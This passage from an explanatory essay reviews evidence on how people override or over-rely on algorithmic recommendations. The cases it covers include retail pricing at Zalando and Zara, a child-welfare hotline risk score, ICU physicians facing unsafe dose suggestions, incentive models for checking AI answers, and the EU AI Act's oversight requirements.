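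Managers may not notice by themselves where an updated forecast has become worse. Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, found that when an update changed an AI's explanations, people were no more or less inclined to adopt its recommendations, though their trust in it and satisfaction with it could change. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people who get little feedback on a model's performance judge it by how often it agrees with them. If the new forecast and the manager both underestimate demand for bread on the day of a fair, she may trust the forecast more because they agree, even though it has become worse for such days.

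After an algorithm is retrained, warnings and endorsements should be more reliable than remembered rules, as long as someone recomputes them from the new training data. For example, once the records include a 34-degree day, a range check stops flagging such days, but a manager who has learned to distrust the forecast above 30 degrees will keep distrusting it.

An experiment could test what helps people adjust to an update by teaching three groups an algorithm's weak spots and then updating it so that the weak spots change. One group would be told nothing about the update, another only that it had happened, and the third which kinds of case had improved and which had become worse. Comparing them with a fourth group that had no lessons would show whether outdated lessons leave people worse off than no lessons, as they do in the example with the red circles. An announcement alone is a general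 caution, so it might make people doubt the algorithm even where it is as good as before.

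## Do the gains carry over to real workplaces?

The gains could shrink or vanish in a shop or a hospital, though they are a good reason to try the same teaching there. The experiments on warnings, endorsements and lists of inputs took place online, with tasks the researchers had designed and could score exactly. The physicians who used the traffic light were judging written cases. The store manager, by contrast, places real orders, and nobody tells her afterwards what the best order would have been.

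The most direct evidence would come from a field experiment. A company would give all employees the algorithm's recommendations, and would also give a randomly chosen group warnings, a list of the algorithm's inputs or lessons on its weak spots. It would then compare how well each group chose when to deviate. Researchers do not seem to have published such an experiment, though one may exist and be hard to find, because people in retail, medicine and computing describe the same problem in different words.

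Randomised experiments with working systems exist, but they vary something other than training. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes one at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. For 17 days in August 2024, 302 customer-service workers supervised an AI agent on the chats it could handle, while 345 others answered every chat themselves. This design measures the effect of introducing the agent, so it cannot show whether teaching the supervisors when to step in would help.

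The rest of the workplace evidence shows how people deviate without special training in doing it well. It can still show whether they have anything useful to add to the algorithm's recommendations, and whether their mistakes are the kind that training could fix.

### Overrides that cost money and overrides that make it

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a car parts retailer. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) report in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* that merchants in the experiment overrode a data-driven tool 71.24% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.77%. But the overrides raised profitability for products in the growth stage and lowered it for products in decline, probably because the tool has little sales history for a new product, so the merchant's knowledge of the market adds more.

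A trainer could use this finding to teach merchants to change the recommendation for growing products and leave it alone for declining ones. The rule would be easy to apply, because merchants usually know which products are new. Nobody seems to have tested whether merchants who learn it make more money. The results are also averages, so some overrides may be bad for growing products or good for declining ones. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) cautions that the finding may not hold in another period or industry.

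Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, blocked some of its managers' overrides. Its algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country, and category managers can replace it with a larger one. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two field experiments in which the company ignored managers' discounts on randomly chosen products. The managers did not know about the first experiment.

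| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Products | About 33,000 in 12 countries | About 650,000 in 8 countries |
| Overrides blocked | Only the half that Zalando expected to do worst | All |
| Length | 15 days | 13 days |
| Effect on price | +30% | +14% |
| Effect on units sold | −65% | −39% |
| Effect on profit | +237% | No significant change |

The figures for the second experiment cover only products that managers had tried to reprice. Blocking every override did not raise profit, because it stopped good ones as well as bad ones. When Huelden and colleagues split the overrides by expected quality, blocking the better half reduced profit, while the increase from blocking the worse half was not statistically significant.

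The 237% change in profit may be misleading, because the baseline profit could have been close to zero, which would make even a small change look large. Two weeks is also a short time in fashion, and a shop that sells 65% fewer coats this week still has to clear the unsold ones later.

Zalando predicted how good an override would be by comparing the profit margin it expected at the algorithm's price with the margin it expected at the manager's price. On average, this showed in advance which overrides would do badly. Zalando could also use the comparison to warn managers ("this discount will probably lose money"), who could still keep the discount if they knew about a trend the forecast had missed. Huelden and colleagues tested only blocking, so we don't know whether managers would use such a warning well.

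The managers set one discount for a product in every country, a habit like those seen in the laboratory. A manager who thought a pair of boots was selling badly in Germany would cut the price in Spain too. But the managers looked after categories of about 39,000 products on average, and one discount per product kept the work manageable. Teaching them that countries differ might change little unless they also had time to set different discounts for different countries.

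Hiring managers also seem to override algorithms badly. Carrier Management (2015), a trade publication, reported on research covering more than 300,000 hires in low-skill service jobs at 15 companies. Managers chose worse candidates than a job test's algorithm recommended. The researchers judged candidates by how long they stayed in the job, so hiring a better worker who left sooner would count as a mistake.

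### Hotline staff and a broken score

Overrides look better at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide whether to send a social worker to investigate a call about possible abuse or neglect. Starting in August 2016, a tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on administrative records. If the part of the score predicting a child's removal from home reached 18, the screen labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

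Because of a system fault, some inputs reached the tool as zeros, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the staff's decisions on 11,802 calls. Staff investigated 66% of all the cases that the screen marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those that the fault had wrongly marked. The 66% includes the wrongly marked cases, so the gap between rightly and wrongly marked cases must be wider than nine points. For example, if a fifth of the marks were wrong, staff investigated about 68% of the rightly marked cases.

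The difference was larger when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Of the families investigated in that range, social workers then opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and 15% of the others. When the score was too high, staff noticeably corrected for the error only in the highest range.

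A "wrong" score here is one that differs from what the tool should have calculated, and even a correctly calculated score could be a poor prediction. The opened cases are therefore the better evidence that staff were right to deviate.

It is less clear that the hotline staff noticed anything wrong with the score. Someone who always averages the score with her own reading of the file would also deviate from the score more when the fault had lowered it. So the data show that staff had useful information of their own, but not that they knew when to distrust the tool.

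De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons for the result. Staff could still open the original records, which held the correct information, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The study is retrospective, so it cannot separate the two. The researchers also ask whether staff hired after the tool arrived would do as well. If not, new staff might need lessons in reading the records without a score.

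### What advisers and judges add

College advisers also seem to have private information. *Discretion in the Loop* examines five advisers at Georgia State University who had an algorithm's early warnings about at-risk students. The advisers recorded which of 20 kinds of help they gave at each of 5,269 meetings, such as recommending a schedule or career counselling.

The researchers paired students whose administrative records were nearly identical and randomly swapped the advisers' actions within pairs in the data. If advisers had acted only on the records, and their actions had no effect on students, the swaps should not have systematically changed how well the actions predicted later results. They did change it for five kinds of help, which made up about two thirds of the actions analysed (5,615 of 8,385). The advisers' notes mention money troubles, family circumstances and career plans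 that the records would not contain.

Two thirds is probably the largest share of help that the advisers could have based on such knowledge, because it counts every use of any kind of help that passed the test. Passing the test is necessary for skilled targeting but does not prove it. For example, a student who asks for help with next term's schedule is likely to return next term whatever the adviser does. Because the algorithm's past risk scores were unavailable, nobody can tell when the advisers departed from them.

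The advising programme as a whole raised the six-year graduation rate at Georgia State by seven percentage points. Georgia State was the only one of the trial's eleven institutions with significant gains, so the programme did not reliably produce the same result with different advisers.

The evidence from judges who see defendants' risk scores is more worrying. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research finding that pretrial risk scores reduced detention less than reformers had hoped, or not at all, largely because judges varied so much in how closely they followed the scores. In Kentucky, judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and judges in whiter counties followed the scores more closely. Both patterns widened the racial gap in detention.

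They also describe a study of sentencing recommendations in Maryland that contained human errors. Judges tended to follow mistakenly light recommendations for violent offences but to discount mistakenly harsh ones. Hotline staff were also better at correcting errors in one direction, in their case scores that were too low. A lesson about an algorithm's errors would therefore need examples of errors in both directions, since people may already be catching the kind they fear most.

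### When a company raises adherence

Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, gave its country managers a tool that recommended prices for clearance sales. The tool raised revenue by almost 6% in a 2008 pilot, but after the wider launch in 2010 managers often ignored it. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, found that managers were still following their old rule of thumb of clearing the stock before the sale ended. The longer a group of products would take to sell out, the more likely managers were to change its price, usually to less than the tool advised.

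In 2011 Zara's screen began to show managers the revenue measure that the tool was designed to maximise. This had no significant effect on how often they followed the recommendations. In 2012 Zara added the manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year as a comparison. Adherence among managers of franchised stores then rose by about 9.5 percentage points from a base of 46.4%, relative to managers in countries where Zara owned the stores.

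Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca measured the share of prices on which managers followed the tool. That cannot show whether managers got better at judging which recommendations to keep and which to change. Revenue improved overall, but other things could have changed between 2010 and 2013, and following a good tool more often would raise revenue even if managers' judgement had not improved.

The quarter of franchise managers who had followed the tool least raised their adherence by 15.3 points, the next quarter by 5.5 and the third by almost nothing, while the quarter who had followed it most lowered theirs by 4.7. The screen may have reached the people who needed it, but some managers probably had an unusually low or high season before the change and would have moved back towards the average anyway. Zara also changed the screen for all managers at once and used feedback from managers of its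 own stores to design it, so there was no randomly chosen control group.

### Physicians at a simulated bedside

Simulation falls between written cases and real wards. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care physicians in a mock ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw recommendations supposedly from an AI and chose the doses again. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and the other two were for unsafe, extreme doses.

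Physicians said they would stop a machine from giving the AI's recommended dose for 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. For 92% of the unsafe ones, they would have either stopped the dose or asked for a senior opinion. The 83% and 29% give a *d′* of about 1.5, compared with 0.53 for the French pupils after their workshop, though extreme doses are probably easier to spot than a vague prompt.

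The 29% of safe recommendations that physicians stopped would matter more if unsafe ones were rare, as with the detector's false alarms. If one in 50 recommendations were unsafe instead of one in three, only about 6% of those that physicians stopped would be unsafe, compared with about 59% here. But stopping a safe dose is not always a mistake, because experts disagree about the best treatment for sepsis and the physicians' own doses varied widely.

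Festor and colleagues found that physicians could recognise many of the AI's dangerous doses when asked, but the weight they gave its recommendations when prescribing did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe doses. This resembles the constant weights that people gave algorithms in the demand experiment.

Eye-tracking glasses recorded usable data for 19 of the physicians. These physicians looked at the AI's screen about 37% more after an unsafe recommendation, but not significantly more at the patient's chart, the monitor or the AI's explanations. They seem to have noticed a problem without looking further for its cause.

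The nurse then tried up to three times to change each physician's decision on one unsafe recommendation. Two of the 38, both junior, switched from stopping it to accepting it. Festor and colleagues think a short briefing on the technology's benefits, limits and legal position could have prevented this, but they did not test one. The physicians also had no time pressure and no other patients, which made the simulation easier than working on a real ward.

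### What is different at work

Feedback at work is often late, and sometimes it never comes. If the forecast recommends 120 tubs and the manager orders 80, she may sell all 80 and never learn whether she could have sold 120. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a model of a similar problem by De Véricourt and Gurkan, in which a doctor finds out whether the machine was right only if she takes a biopsy. Even a perfectly rational person may then fail to learn how good the machine is and keep overruling it some of the time indefinitely. Practice with feedback helped in the laboratory, but workplaces may not provide it.

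Experimenters can also score each answer against the best one, but at work people may not agree on what the best answer is. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite research suggesting that some packers at Alibaba chose larger boxes than the algorithm recommended because it saved them effort. These packers were not wrong about the algorithm, so telling them where it fails would not change what they did.

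Alerts are also less reliable in real workplaces. In the *Warnings and Endorsements* experiments, every alert appeared on the right kind of case, but a detector in a shop could easily raise more false alarms than true ones.

Snyder and colleagues, cited in *Discretion in the Loop*, found that people rely on algorithms more when they have to decide quickly. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite research that links time pressure and complex tasks to over-adherence. A manager with ten minutes for 200 products will not work through a six-step routine for each one. Accountability can reduce over-reliance, since people who expect to justify their decisions show less automation bias. But a manager who has to explain only her overrides has a reason to follow every forecast.

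The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2022) describes a field experiment in which Japanese vending-machine workers got an algorithm's advice on which drinks to stock. The company rewarded them for higher sales, but they were unwilling to follow the advice, mainly because it meant more work. According to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, which relays a Business Insider report, Amazon warehouse managers repeatedly overrode an AI system for planning staff, particularly when it seemed to threaten their own area's productivity.

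Of the differences between experiments and workplaces, expertise is the most likely to make the gains from training larger in workplaces. Crowd workers have little private information about fake hotel reviews, but hotline staff, advisers and buyers know things that aren't in any database. They may also understand a warning more quickly.

### Would well-trained people still follow bad advice?

One objection is that teaching cannot cure over-adherence because over-adherence can be a rational response to the job. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) set this out in a simple model. A person can accept the AI's answer or work out her own. She gains *γ* if the final answer is right, loses *β* if it is wrong, and pays an effort cost *λ* if she works it out herself. Write *P*(AI) and *P*(H) for the chances that the AI and she are right. She does best to accept the AI's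 answer whenever

*P*(AI) ≥ *P*(H) − *λ* / (*γ* + *β*).

Suppose a right order earns the manager £2, a wrong one loses her £2, and working out her own order takes effort she values at 40p. The last term is then 0.4 / 4, or 10 percentage points. If she would be right 80% of the time and the forecast 72%, accepting the forecast earns her 88p on average, while working out her own order earns her 80p after subtracting the effort. She therefore accepts the less accurate forecast, even though she knows exactly how accurate both are.

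Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus *θ* for a correct answer that the person worked out herself. A bonus of *λ* / *P*(H), which is 50p for the manager, exactly offsets the effort.

An experiment on bonuses gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs with an AI's help. One group earned the same for every right answer. A second group got less for each right answer but a bonus for any they worked out themselves. A third group got a larger bonus, but only on photographs where the AI was not confident.

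| | No bonus | Bonus everywhere | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that were right | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Same, where people tend to beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| AI's answer accepted where it tends to beat people | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The targeted bonus raised accuracy by one percentage point overall. It also made people less likely to accept the AI's answer on photographs where they should have. Many who rejected the AI's answer to earn a bonus then entered the same answer themselves, which explains how accuracy on those photographs could still rise.

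The evidence for the gain in accuracy is weaker than the paper's *p*-values suggest. The one-point gain is 0.09 standard deviations, which in groups of 60 would ordinarily give a *t* statistic of about 0.5. Holstein and colleagues report 5.04, presumably because their weighting made each group count as a much larger sample. The drop in reliance is large enough to hold up without the weighting. People with the targeted bonus also worked more slowly, so they got about 15.4 photographs right in five minutes, compared with about 16.3 for people without a bonus. An employer who pays by the hour might therefore not benefit from the targeted bonus.

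The objection is still a good one, because knowledge alone won't make people check an answer if the effort outweighs what they gain. But in the model, people already know *P*(AI) and *P*(H) in each case, and the purpose of teaching is to give them that knowledge. The targeted bonus also depended on information about where the AI was weak, and the untargeted bonus, which lacked it, lowered accuracy. Holstein and colleagues themselves describe incentives as one cause alongside the cognitive ones.

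Teaching can also reduce the effort cost. If the manager knows that the forecast leaves out street fairs, she only has to think about those. With 10p of effort instead of 40p, the threshold moves by 2.5 points instead of 10, and she would do the work in the example above. Higher stakes also reduce this shift, because the effort cost is divided by *γ* + *β*.

The model predicts that people will follow advice too often, so it doesn't explain the merchants who followed a tool too rarely, overriding it 71% of the time. It does fit the vending-machine workers if following the advice is what takes effort. In both workplaces, a bonus for independent work could make matters worse.

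### Changing the recommendation instead of the person

A company could also leave people as they are and design recommendations that work well despite their deviations. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet model a person who has a usual way of deciding and follows the algorithm only part of the time. If she follows it with probability *θ* (a different use of the letter from the bonus above), what she actually does is a mixture:

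actual policy = *θ* × recommended policy + (1 − *θ*) × usual policy.

The algorithm should then recommend whatever makes this mixture do best, which may differ from what would be best if she always followed it. Suppose a shop can earn £70 by cutting a price moderately now, or £100 by holding the price this week and cutting it sharply next week. Holding earns nothing if the sharp cut never comes, and the manager's usual policy is never to cut sharply. If she follows recommendations 90% of the time, holding earns £90 on average, so the algorithm should recommend it. If she follows them half the time, holding earns £50 on average, so the algorithm should recommend the moderate cut.

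Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that when an algorithm is designed without allowing for deviations, even rare ones can make the results arbitrarily worse than both the algorithm's plan and the person's old practice. A plan that depends on every step can fail badly when somebody skips one.

Alibaba tried a simpler version in its warehouses. The algorithm that chose box sizes didn't account for items that fold or compress, so packers often found that an order fitted in a smaller box. Sun and colleagues predicted which recommendations packers were more than 50% likely to overrule, and changed those. According to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, non-adherence fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. The packers didn't have to learn anything, and the new recommendations reflected what they knew about folding. George Mason University's summary of the car-parts study similarly suggests that buyers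 could choose which products to stock and leave the algorithm to divide the stock between shops.

This approach conflicts with teaching in one respect. If the shop inflates the forecast because the manager usually cuts it, and she then learns to adjust it only for what she knows about the street fair, she will start from a number that is too high. The designers would have to re-estimate her behaviour after every lesson. Recommendations adjusted for people's habits seem better suited to workers who make thousands of similar decisions, like the packers, than to a manager who may know something new each week.

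### What the law asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act sets rules for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as many used in hiring or credit. Once those rules apply, organisations that use these systems will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Overseers should know the system's limitations and their own tendency to over-rely on it, and be able to disregard or override its output.

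People can use specific information about a system's limitations, at least in online experiments. The support for teaching awareness of automation bias is much weaker, because general cautions have had mixed results and the trained physicians still scored 14 points lower when the advice was flawed. The hotline evidence supports giving staff authority to override, since they could decline a "mandatory" case with a supervisor's approval and often did so for good reasons. Zalando's first experiment shows that people can also use that authority badly.

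Festor and colleagues recommend teaching clinical teams which patients a system is for, when to use it and what its limits are. An organisation could give that training and record attendance without finding out whether anyone's decisions had improved.

An organisation that requires everyone to take the training could use the rollout to test whether the gains carry over to its work. It could start teams on the course in a random order, a few each month, and compare the teams that have taken it with those still waiting. This is a stepped-wedge design, and *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) includes it among the designs for randomised trials of algorithm-assisted decisions. The organisation would have to record the recommendation, the person's decision and the eventual outcome in every case, including those where the person followed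 the recommendation.
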